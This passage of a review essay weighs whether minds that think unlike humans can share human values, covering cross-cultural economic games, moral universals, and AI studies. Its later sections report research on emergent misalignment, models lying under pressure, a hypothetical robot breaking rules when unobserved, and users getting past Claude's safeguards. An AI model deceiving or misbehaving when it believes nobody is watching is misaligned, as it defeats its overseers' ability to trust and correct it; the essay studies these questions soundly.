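Nobody gives anything up in these dilemmas, but Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, used real money in 15 small-scale societies. In their main experiment, the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, often a day's wages or more, with an anonymous responder from the same community. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who cared only about money and expected this would offer as little as possible.

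People did not behave like that in any society. But average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, to well over half in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. The Machiguenga accepted nearly every offer, including ones that students in rich countries would often reject. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there puts the recipient in the giver's debt.

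Offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more and relied more on cooperation outside the family. A Lamalera whaling boat needs a large crew, and strict rules govern who gets which part of the whale. Machiguenga families traditionally produce most of what they need. Yet an individual's age, sex, wealth or market dealings did not consistently predict what they offered. Na's measures of thinking also showed a clear pattern between societies that mostly disappeared among individuals.

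Players probably treated an unfamiliar game as an example of something they already knew. When the Orma of Kenya played a related game, in which people contribute to a common pot, they recognised it as *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for projects such as building a school. Someone who makes a low offer to an anonymous neighbour may still share generously with their cousins. The games are good evidence that people everywhere give some weight to fairness or to other people's reactions, but they can't show how much anyone cares about others in general.

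### Moral rules in ethnographic records

Anthropologists have recorded what people praise and condemn in hundreds of societies. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched the records of 60 societies, chosen to be culturally distinct, for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property.

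The researchers found 962 passages recording a moral judgment of one of the seven behaviours, and in 961 the behaviour was considered good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration because it showed that a man wasn't afraid of anyone. In that case two of the seven behaviours conflicted, bravery and respect for other people's property. The researchers found most of the seven in most of the societies and in every region of the world.

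Coding the passages by hand took a long time, so Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry (2024) wrote a dictionary of words connected with each behaviour and had a computer count them. In *Moral universals*, they extended the search to 256 societies and again found most of the seven behaviours in most places, with minor variations by region and by how people got their food. The wider coverage helps, but word counts can show that accounts of a society's ethics often mention courage, for example, and not how much courage matters to people there.

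The main objection to both studies is that they record whether people ever praise a behaviour, but not how people rank it against others or to whom they think it applies. Suppose a woman discovers that her brother has stolen a neighbour's goat. In one village, people expect a decent sister to return the goat and name the thief, while in another they expect her to hide it and say nothing. Both villages praise loyalty to family and respect for property, so their records would look the same even though they rank the two values differently.

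Who a moral rule covers may matter even more, since a nearly universal rule against stealing may still offer strangers little protection. People who raid a neighbouring valley for cattle can show courage and loyalty and divide what they steal fairly. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn wrongs less severely if they happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of them.

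Missing information in the records is also hard to interpret. Barrett and Saxe describe a search of 146 societies for rules that impose the same penalty whether or not a harm was intentional. The records had enough information on only 38, and 16 of those had such a rule in some form, usually for killings. The other 108 may have had no such rule, or their ethnographers may never have asked. Curry and colleagues' count has the same gap. It is strong evidence that these seven behaviours are rarely considered bad, but weaker evidence that every society considers all seven good.

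### Similar values and different verdicts

The experiments seem to clash with the surveys, in which people nearly everywhere rank benevolence near the top of their values and power near the bottom. People who say they care about helping others still disagree about whether to punish a man who poisoned a well by mistake, how much of a windfall to share and whether to push someone off a bridge. Part of the clash arises because few of the surveys included people like the Himba or the Machiguenga, who might have ranked the values differently too.

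The rest of the clash is less surprising if verdicts depend on more than values. Two villages might care equally about their children's safety but treat the poisoner differently because one has a river nearby and the other has only the well. A survey would show only their shared concern, and an experiment with a single story would show only their disagreement. Differences in verdicts can therefore make people's values seem more different than they are.

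They can also reveal differences that surveys miss. If both villages had plenty of water and agreed about how careful the man had been, but only one wanted to punish him, the villages would probably disagree about how much an innocent intention should count. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to rate their values, judge the case, and say how dangerous and avoidable they thought the mistake was. None of these studies included all three, so they can't show how much of the disagreement about the well is about values.

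## Experiments and observations on AI systems

Studies of people depend on differences in thinking that already exist because of nature, injury or culture, and these usually come with other differences, such as upbringing. With a computer program, researchers can change only which things it treats as similar and see whether it still learns what people value. They can also train copies of one language model on different material and compare how the copies behave.

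### Similarity judgments and learning what people approve of

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether AI agents learn human values more easily if they have high representational alignment with people, meaning that they judge the same things to be similar. For comparison, a child who thinks of stealing sweets as similar to stealing money needs only one scolding to learn about both, but a child who thinks of it as similar to buying sweets, since both end with a bag of sweets, might learn the wrong lesson.

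The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay for a taxi ride and buying a coffee. Groups of 20 Americans rated every action from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales: morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, enjoyability, difficulty, effect on social status, and effect on popularity. Another 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were.

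The agents then played a *multi-armed bandit*, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the rewards. In each of 1,000 rounds, an agent saw ten actions, chose one, and received a reward roughly equal to that action's human rating. It learned from only 25 of the 50 actions. In a second phase, the agent stopped learning and chose among the other 25, which it could judge only by their similarity to familiar ones. Wynn and colleagues counted any action rated below 50 as a bad choice.

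The agents differed only in which actions they treated as similar. Wynn and colleagues took these similarities from 20 language models, whose judgments correlated with people's at between 0.06 and 0.40. A simplified formula from their analysis shows why similarity matters. If an agent knows the ratings of two actions, its prediction for a new one is:

predicted rating = s × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + k)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the known ratings, measured from the midpoint of 50, k is how similar the two known actions are to each other, and s is how similar the new action is to each of them. Suppose stealing the quarter scores −30, refusing to pay for the taxi scores −40, and k is 0.6. The new action is demanding that a taxi driver buy you dinner. If s is 0.8, the agent predicts −35 and avoids it. If s is 0.2, the agent predicts −9 and might well try it.

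Agents with more human-like similarities chose better among the new actions. The correlation between representational alignment and average reward was 0.63 for morality, 0.60 for loyalty and 0.35 for fairness. It was positive on all ten scales except difficulty, perhaps because what people find difficult depends on their own abilities.

The results from the learning phase are less clear. More human-like agents earned higher average rewards on every scale, but for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty they also made slightly more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues explain that these agents chose more actions rated just below 50 and far fewer rated near 0. So human-like similarities seem to have prevented serious harms during learning, but not minor ones.

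Wynn and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for nearly all these correlations, but with 20 language models a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant. They apparently counted each model's 100 runs as separate evidence. A control experiment is more convincing. When judging the morality of new actions, an agent using people's own similarity judgments made about 18 bad choices in 1,000, while an agent that treated descriptions of similar length as similar made 438.

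That comparison has a weakness too. People probably consider stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver similar partly because both are wrong. If so, their similarity judgments already contain some of their values, and the agent started with some of the information it was supposed to learn.

The experiment also does not settle whether an agent that thinks like us would share our values. The researchers built each agent to pursue reward and used human approval as the reward, so they tested how easily an agent learns what people approve of. Some psychopathic offenders also know what people approve of but give it little weight.

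Current chatbots hardly need this kind of help, evidently because they have already learned which actions people disapprove of. When Wynn and colleagues had nine language models play the game by reading the descriptions, most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, and the correlation between representational alignment and reward fell to 0.10.

### High, low and middling alignment

AI models that are somewhat more human-like don't always perform better. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 computer vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The most human-like models were best at learning new categories from a few examples, but the least human-like did better than those in the middle. The same pattern appeared with photographs that most models misclassify. By one measure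 of alignment, the five most human-like models identified 60 per cent of these photographs, the five closest to average alignment identified 10 per cent, and the five least human-like identified 31 per cent.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this U-shaped pattern from information theory. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat or a kettle?" If the student's own sense of similarity disagrees with the teacher's on a fraction ε of such questions, the useful information in each answer, in bits, is:

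C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

When they disagree on a tenth of the questions, each answer carries 0.53 bits of information, and when they disagree on half, it carries none. When they disagree on nine-tenths, it carries 0.53 bits again, because the student can reverse every answer.

However, a student with an unrelated way of seeing things would disagree about half the time, which is the worst case. The formula favours a student who sees things backwards, and few working vision models are likely to do that. Much of the U-shape in the data may instead come from a few successful designs, since all the models in one family, BEiT, combined very low alignment with good learning from few examples. Still, those designs show that a model can learn well without human-like representations, at least when recognising pictures.

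### Whether shared concepts must come first

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that an AI can't reliably work out what people value unless it first understands the concepts they use. Their main example concerns a woman called Alice who wants a coffee:

1. Alice strongly prefers a local bakery to a fast food restaurant.
2. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that happens to be unlocked.
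3. Alice doesn't realise that she can walk through the building, so she goes to the fast food restaurant.
4. An observer who knows the building is unlocked, and assumes that Alice knows too, concludes that she prefers fast food.

The observer makes this mistake by using the standard version of *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method for inferring what people want from what they do. The standard version assumes that people plan with an accurate picture of the world. Rane and colleagues' version jointly estimates what Alice wants and what she believes about the buildings.

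Suppose an observer sees Alice make three trips in different parts of the city. On one trip the bakery is on an open street, and she goes there. On the other two it is in a closed courtyard, and she gets fast food. Suppose also that people choose the place they prefer 95 per cent of the time when they think they can reach it, and that the observer starts with no idea which one Alice prefers. An observer who assumes she knows she can reach the courtyards through unlocked buildings will be 95 per cent sure that she prefers fast food. An observer who thinks there is an even chance that she doesn't know this will be 91 per cent sure that she prefers the bakery.

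Rane and colleagues found the same contrast in simulated mazes. The standard program was confidently wrong in the case that matches Alice's, while the new one was right. They showed the paths to 100 people, and 70 per cent worked out the preference correctly in this case, compared with at least 98 per cent in three easier ones. They report that the new program's answers correlated with people's at 0.97, against 0.76 for the standard one, but each figure comes from only four cases.

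The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the title. The successful observer knows the building is open, so it doesn't share Alice's picture of the city. It only has to consider that her picture may differ from its own. An AI with very strange concepts might therefore still learn what people want, provided it can also represent their concepts.

Inferring a person's beliefs could be hard outside a maze. Rane and colleagues gave their program only two possible beliefs to choose between, one of which was correct. If a man turns down a loan from his younger brother, a program that has no concept like humiliation might conclude that he doesn't need the money.

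In *Beneficial Misalignment*, a blog post from Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, Cheung (2026) takes the contrary view that developers should align outcomes and let a system's internal features differ from people's. Cheung's example is the second game of the program AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played a move that a human had about a one in 10,000 chance of playing, and it won the game. Cheung argues that forcing a system to process information as people do would limit it to what people can achieve.

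This argument works well for ability but less well for values. Everyone agrees on who has won a game of Go, and cures, which Cheung also mentions, are fairly easy to recognise. But if someone asks an AI to help choose a care home for their father, much of the AI's task is to work out what would count as a good outcome, and it may need to understand how the family thinks to do so.

### How unlike human thinking current models are

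*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On average, the same five models answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86 per cent of groups. About three-quarters of all wrong answers were mistakes about what was in an image.

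People and models also did badly on different tasks. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the tasks models did worst on. Models from different companies often failed at the same things. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models did poorly on the same variant and mostly solved the other three.

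This probably exaggerates the difference, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Even so, such systems have helped solve famous mathematical problems, and few people who could do that would struggle to count mugs. The gap between analytic and holistic thinkers is tiny by comparison.

Models look more human in how they organise everyday concepts. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared similarity judgments from 77 freely downloadable models with those from more than 12,000 people. The models chose which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. Models trained to follow instructions matched people better than models without that training, and model size made little difference. How human-like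 a model's concepts are therefore depends partly on its training.

The match is weaker for language that depends on social context. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and four models interpreted sentences, including some that used sarcasm or Gen Z slang. GPT-4's interpretations were the most similar to people's and Llama's the least, but on sarcasm and slang the models agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

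*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) calls AI agents that behave differently from one another "neurodivergent", but it provides no evidence about neurodivergent people.

### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked for values in 308,210 conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They used conversations from one week in February 2025 and left out those mainly about facts. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence a reply. For example, if someone complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the reply expresses "personal agency".

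The researchers found 3,307 different values, but a few were far more common than the rest. Helpfulness and professionalism each appeared in 23 per cent of conversations, and transparency in 17 per cent. Schwartz's ten human values all had some equivalent on the list. But any good employee would display most of the common values at work. A receptionist who is helpful and professional all day may be kind or may just want to keep the job, and we would learn more from seeing what they refuse to do.

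Claude supported the user's values in 43 per cent of conversations and resisted them in about 5 per cent. Strong resistance mostly occurred when people wanted harmful or unethical content, and Claude then tended to state its values, such as preventing harm, more openly. Claude expressed the same value as the user 20 per cent of the time when it was supportive, but only 1 per cent of the time when it strongly resisted. So at least some of its values aren't copied from the user. Values such as "dominance" and "amorality" were very rare, and Huang and colleagues suspected that they appeared because users had got around Claude's safeguards.

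This is broadly what Anthropic intended. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its later statement of the character it wants Claude to have, calls for a model that is helpful, honest, thoughtful and "caring about the world". However, Claude models also did the labelling, and they may share the blind spots of the model under study. Human reviewers agreed with nearly 99 per cent of the labels they checked, which suggests that the labels fit the replies, but their agreement can't show why Claude gave those replies.

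Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2026 in *Claude's values across models and languages*. The company sampled conversations evenly across three Claude models and 20 languages and sorted the values into 339 groups, according to hilaryan's newsletter article *One Model, Many Personalities*. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the values differed systematically between models and between languages. However, the four dimensions Anthropic used to summarise them captured only about 15 per cent of the variation left after accounting for the task, the topic and the user's own values.

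### Values inferred from choices

Models seldom have to give up one value for another in conversation. For *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values support different actions and the model has to pick one. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four freely available models on 49 of them, one value per copy. They then measured how training on one value affected all the others.

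Their score compares the share of conflicts in which a model sides with a value before training (a) and after training (a′):

score = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rises, or (a′ − a) / a if it falls

Suppose a model sides with honesty in 40 per cent of the conflicts that involve honesty, and in 55 per cent after training on patience. The score is the 15-point gain divided by the largest possible gain, 60 points, which is 0.25.

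The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted these side effects, correlating with the scores at just 0.05. Similarity in the model's internal activity when it acted on each value was a much better predictor, with correlations of up to 0.45, though that still leaves most of the variation unexplained. A developer who trains a model on one good value therefore can't tell from its name which others will come with it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice. In people, empathic concern goes with caring more about harm, but a model that has learned to sound sympathetic may just have become more likely to agree with whoever is talking to it.

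The pattern of which values were close together inside a model correlated at 0.84 on average across models of different sizes, from two developers, with two kinds of training. Liu and colleagues see this as early evidence that models share a "value space". But the models are similar in design and learned from similar text, so this is weak evidence that very different minds would arrive at the same arrangement.

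### Narrow training that changes a model's character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it behave badly in general. They trained language models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

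The two trained models resemble the honest and dishonest accountants, who work alike for different reasons. Both models had the same design and were trained to write the same flawed code, but only one version of the training implied that the writer was willing to harm the user. This suggests that a language model's way of thinking doesn't determine what it appears to value.

Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation. The training may strengthen a bad character, or persona, that the model had already learned to imitate. The model may infer intentions from the examples. Or the effect may come from the mechanics of training itself. These could all be partly true.

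The evidence for a persona is fairly direct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity that was present before the harmful training. Blocking this pattern during the training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. On this account, harmful training mostly selects one of the many characters the model can already play.

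The change also varies by question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model can become much worse on some questions than on others, and that its internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which. A single misalignment rate doesn't show this variation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that the rate can change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the rate doesn't distinguish bad values from a general loss of ability. For example, a model that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine may be malicious or may just have become worse at medicine.

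### Good answers and honest conduct

A model that gives good answers to questions about its aims may still behave badly when it has a reason to. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, before any harmful training, gave no misaligned answers to open-ended questions but scored only 56 per cent on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure to lie. Someone who had read only those answers would probably have expected it to be more honest.

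Training the model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 41 per cent, but its honesty score fell only to 46 per cent. The researchers then used two methods to adjust the model's internal activity and make it more honest. Its honesty score rose to between 75 and 79 per cent, well above where it had started, but it still gave misaligned answers 21 to 24 per cent of the time. A model can evidently become more honest without losing its other bad tendencies.

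## Whether findings about humans carry over to AI

Many autistic people have trouble reading others and still give other people's welfare about the usual weight. This may not show that an AI system could also think differently from us and share our values, because autistic and non-autistic people both grow up in human families, with human bodies and brains that follow much the same plan. People may agree on what matters only because they are so alike compared with the other minds that could exist, in which case even a very unusual person would be a poor guide to AI.

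### Why human minds may be nearly alike

The main argument comes from genetics. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, start from complex adaptations, structures such as eyes that natural selection has built from many parts working together. Building one takes hundreds or thousands of genes, and the parts have to fit each other. But sexual reproduction shuffles two parents' genes in every generation. If one parent carried the genes for one design of heart and the other carried the genes for a very different one, their child would inherit a random mixture and might have no working heart. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that nearly everyone must carry all the genes for any complex adaptation.

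The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and 10 per cent of people have each one, independently of the others. The chance that somebody has all six is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

Only one person in a million would have all six genes. If that person has a single copy of each, each copy has an even chance of being passed to a child, so only one child in 64 would inherit all six from them. The genes would rarely do anything useful together, so natural selection wouldn't spread them.

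The exact figure depends on what the 10 per cent refers to, because people have two copies of most genes. If 10 per cent of all the copies are the useful version, and one copy is enough, then 19 per cent of people have each gene and about one person in 21,000 has all six, which is still far too few. The more genes an adaptation needs, the more common each one must be. If it needs 100 genes and 99 per cent of people have each one, only 37 per cent have the full set. This exaggerates the problem, because real organs can often work with a part missing, but most people evidently need most of the parts.

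Complex adaptations can still evolve one gene at a time. A first gene spreads because it is useful on its own. Once nearly everyone has it, a second gene that works only alongside the first becomes useful too, and so on.

People differ genetically in many ways. Tooby and Cosmides think parasites are the main reason, since a germ adapted to one person's proteins can easily infect anyone with the same proteins. They compare people to three houses, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't move into the others, but all three have the same layout for the people living in them. They also report that 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within local groups and only 7 per cent between "races", so there is no sign of separate human types.

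On this account, most inherited psychological differences are adjustments to mechanisms that everyone has. For instance, everyone might have the same mechanism for controlling aggression, while some people get angry more easily. Stomachs also vary in size and acidity without differing in basic design.

Something that everyone has can't explain the differences between people, which limits what research on human values can show. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, so genetic differences explain almost none of the variation in leg number, even though genes specify legs. Suppose that everyone who filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire had the same inborn mechanism for caring about others. The mechanism could be the main reason they cared about anyone, and researchers would still have found no correlation between having it and caring. An AI system might lack the mechanism that all of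 those people shared.

In a companion essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky imagines a map of all possible minds, on which humans occupy "a tiny little dot". He writes that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Roughly two to the power of a trillion designs fit in a trillion bits, so a claim that all such minds would do something, or that none would, has that many chances to be wrong.

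### How much variety the argument allows

Natural selection can keep two variants in a population indefinitely if each does better when it is rare. For example, predators learn to look for the most common colour of prey, so the rarer colours survive. Social behaviour could work the same way. Cheats might do well in a village where nearly everyone is trusting but badly where most people cheat, so a steady minority of them persists.

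Tooby and Cosmides accept this, but argue that a complicated strategy would still need genes that everyone carries, plus something to select between the strategies. A single gene can do this, as when a gene on the Y chromosome starts male development, and so can the environment. Nest temperature determines an alligator's sex, and diet determines whether an ant becomes a worker or a queen. These examples weaken the argument as a claim about minds, because they show that shared genes don't guarantee similar adults. Worker and queen ants carry the same genes but live completely different lives. Tooby and Cosmides say only that nobody has found such sharply distinct types among humans, apart from those of age and sex.

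One reader of Yudkowsky's essay also objected that a gene can spread even if only 20 per cent of the population has the gene it depends on. Its average advantage is then a fifth as large, which may be enough if it does no harm to people who lack the other gene. This works for two genes but not for many, because a gene that needed five others, each at 20 per cent, would be useful to only about one person in 3,000.

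Another reader pointed out that people might all have the capacity for pity but differ enormously in how much they feel, and that some seem to feel none. Tooby and Cosmides agree that many genes with small effects can add up to differences like these. The argument from genetics therefore predicts that people share a mechanism, but is much less informative about how strongly it works in each person. For values, the strength is often what matters, since a robber's capacity for pity does little to protect the victim if the robber barely feels any.

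Both papers allow that a single change can also disable a mechanism that took hundreds of genes to build. One of Tooby and Cosmides's examples is phenylketonuria, in which a fault in one gene can badly damage the brain. An injury can have a similar effect, and may have done so in the two adults with frontal damage from infancy. So although most people may lie close together on Yudkowsky's map, a few are missing something that nearly everyone else has. These people are especially informative, because removing a part is a good way to find out what it does. Tooby and Cosmides describe genetic differences as natural experiments on our shared adaptations.

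The size of the space of possible minds is also a poor guide to which minds developers will build. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), expects real AI systems to occupy only a small part of that space, as humans do. Pope's first reason is that real-world data usually fills a tiny part of the space it could fill. Photographs, for instance, are a small fraction of the possible arrangements of coloured dots, nearly all of which look like static. The second is that machine learning so far uses processes fairly similar to human ones. Pope's argument is a good reply to those that simply count possible minds, but it does not show that the part AI systems occupy is anywhere near ours.

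### What a narrow sample does to a correlation

If humans do occupy a small region, correlations among them may be misleading. Among dachshunds, leg length probably tells you little about which dog will win a race. Among all dogs it tells you a good deal. This is range restriction again, the problem that may have hidden weak relationships among the mostly liberal visitors to YourMorals.org. The standard formula is:

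r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the wide population, r′ is the correlation in the narrow one, and u is the spread of the first trait in the narrow population divided by its spread in the wide one.

To derive the formula, suppose that thinking style and values each have a standard deviation of 1 across all minds and correlate at r. A straight line with slope r then relates them, and values scatter around it with variance 1 − r². Among humans, thinking style has a standard deviation of only u, so the line contributes r²u² to the variance of human values, while the scatter still contributes 1 − r². The correlation among humans is the standard deviation that comes from the line, ru, divided by the total standard deviation, √(r²u² + 1 − r²).

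| Correlation across all minds | Among humans if u = 0.5 | If u = 0.2 | If u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

If humans have a tenth of the full spread of thinking styles, a correlation of 0.8 between thinking style and values across all minds would be 0.13 among humans. Most psychologists would call that small and might conclude that values barely depend on thinking style.

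The calculation also works in reverse. Among the 3,458 women in Greenberg and colleagues' larger sample, systemizing and care correlated at −0.09. That implies a correlation across all minds of −0.18 if u is 0.5, and −0.67 if u is 0.1. So although strong systemizers care almost as much as other people, a far more extreme systemizer might care very little.

But the same correction raises the women's correlation between empathy and care from 0.29 to 0.95. An empathy questionnaire is unlikely to predict the values of every possible mind almost perfectly, so the formula is probably unreliable when stretched this far.

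The formula relies on three assumptions:

1. The same straight line relates thinking style to values everywhere, including far outside the human range.
2. The scatter around the line is the same for humans as for other minds.
3. Humans are a narrow sample because of their thinking style, and not because of anything else that affects their values.

The last two are doubtful. If evolution gave people similar drives as well as similar ways of thinking, their values should lie closer to the line than those of minds in general. If the scatter shrinks by the same factor as the spread of thinking styles, the correlation among humans equals the correlation across all minds, and a weak result among humans does indicate a weak relationship. So the argument that humans are nearly alike partly undermines the statistical worry based on it. But questionnaire errors add scatter that doesn't shrink, which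 makes the correlation weaker among humans than across all minds.

Nobody knows the value of u. To calculate it, researchers would need a measure of thinking style that applies to every kind of mind and a way to weight each possible mind. The AI systems that companies are likely to build would be a more sensible population to study, but most of them don't exist yet. The formula shows that studies of people could miss a strong relationship, but it provides no evidence that one exists.

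### Learning from the only known case

In 2022, Pope and another AI safety researcher, Alex Turner, argued that alignment researchers had paid too little attention to humans, the only general intelligences anyone has observed acquiring human values. Genes don't describe a person's children or home town, yet people come to care about both. Some process during each person's lifetime must produce this caring, and researchers can study it.

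A common objection is that evolution made people kind and won't do the same for an AI. Turner answered that evolution explains why humans have the process that makes them kind, but not how that process works. The Wright brothers, for example, did not have to repeat the evolution of birds to build a plane that flew.

Another reply is that people treat each other well partly because they have roughly equal power. We treat weaker animals much worse, so a very powerful AI might treat us badly too. Supporters of Turner and Pope point to loving parents, pet owners and people who give up meat for the animals' sake. These examples show that the powerful can care about the powerless, though parents and pet owners have instincts about babies and small furry creatures that an AI might not have.

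The variation in kindness between people may also be encouraging for AI. Picking the most caring person out of about a thousand takes only as much selection as ten yes-or-no choices, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If so little selection can find someone much kinder than average, whatever produces kindness may have room for improvement. But that person's kindness may come from a favourable combination of genes, parents and luck, which would not give developers a single setting to increase.

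Turner and Pope seem right that people are worth studying. But their argument is about where to look for evidence, and an AI could acquire values by the same process as people only if it worked like a human in the relevant ways.

### Human writing as a shared cause

Language models are connected to people in a way an arbitrary mind would not be, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. That writing includes apologies, wedding speeches, complaints about unfair bosses and arguments over what to do about an ageing parent. If a model and a person both object to cheating a widow, their agreement is probably not a coincidence, because human moral life shaped both.

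Language models learn from human writing, so evidence about humans is more relevant to them than Yudkowsky's map of possible minds suggests. For the same reason, language models are weak evidence about minds that never learned from human writing.

The human writing used to train language models includes fraudsters' emails and convincing villains. A model that can predict what a kind person would write can usually predict what a cruel person would write too, and training it on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it act like the cruel person. A model learns about human values from this writing, but whether it acts on them depends on further training.

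### Innate drives behind kindness

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks that human kindness depends on specific innate drives, meaning parts of the brain's reward system that make some things feel good and others bad. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes the two that matter most for kindness. Sympathy makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think the friend is suffering. A drive for approval makes it pleasant to think people we like or admire think well of us.

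In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes argues that the approval drive works even when nobody is watching, because we imagine what our friends would think. Someone who returns a lost wallet may feel proud on the way home without telling anyone. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the robot follows the rules. The robot would learn to want its owner to notice it following the rules, and might break them when it was sure the owner couldn't see.

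In a talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, Byrnes says high-functioning sociopaths show that a brain-like mind can lack any inherent motive for compassion. Developers could build such a mind by accident, because they would have to add compassion deliberately and don't know how. Raising the AI lovingly wouldn't be enough. Byrnes points out in *Two paths forward* that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees in affectionate homes, and the stories often end with serious injuries. Children learn kindness from a kind family because they already have drives that respond to kind treatment.

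The evidence on psychopathy supports the general idea that someone can reason well and care little. It doesn't show that the two drives Byrnes proposes are what's missing. Autistic people, many of whom clearly have moral concern, gave about as much to charity alone as when someone was watching. This may count against the approval drive, but not if imagined approval also motivates people, because they could then have given for that reason in private too. That possibility makes Byrnes's proposal hard to test by watching what people do.

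Byrnes accepts that today's language models mostly aren't ruthless, because they learned by imitating people who mostly aren't. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that this won't last as developers try to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that achieves very difficult things must have some way of finding the right actions.
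2. It can imitate skilled people, or it can search for whatever actions lead to the outcome it wants.
3. Imitation brings human restraint with it, but can't take an AI far beyond what people already know.
4. Developers want AI that can create new sciences and industries, so they will come to rely on searching for outcomes.
5. Without special precautions, this kind of search removes restraint. An AI that starts out treating lying as bad ends up treating getting caught as bad.

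The third step looks weaker now that language models have helped to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Byrnes could reply that companies also train these models by rewarding success, which is the change the fourth step predicts. The argument would then depend on whether such training removes the restraint a model has learned from human writing. One reader of the essay suggested that a model could keep human-like goals as it became more capable, because it began as an imitation of people. Byrnes expects the human influence to fade if AI systems keep learning from their own discoveries for long enough. Neither view has decisive evidence, and the answer may depend on how developers train the models.

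Copying human drives into an AI might not be enough. People reliably feel sympathy for family and hardly ever for bacteria, but they disagree about much in between. An AI with the same drive might exclude humans from its sympathy, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Sympathy on its own could also lead an AI to keep everyone permanently drugged and blissful.

Human honesty may also depend partly on the risk of getting caught, which a sufficiently powerful AI would hardly face. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that AI systems "remain unconstrained by the social norms" and institutions that restrain people. Byrnes is undecided about how serious this is, since some people behave well because they imagine how they would look to Jesus or a favourite cartoon character, not because someone might report them.

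### What human evidence can still establish

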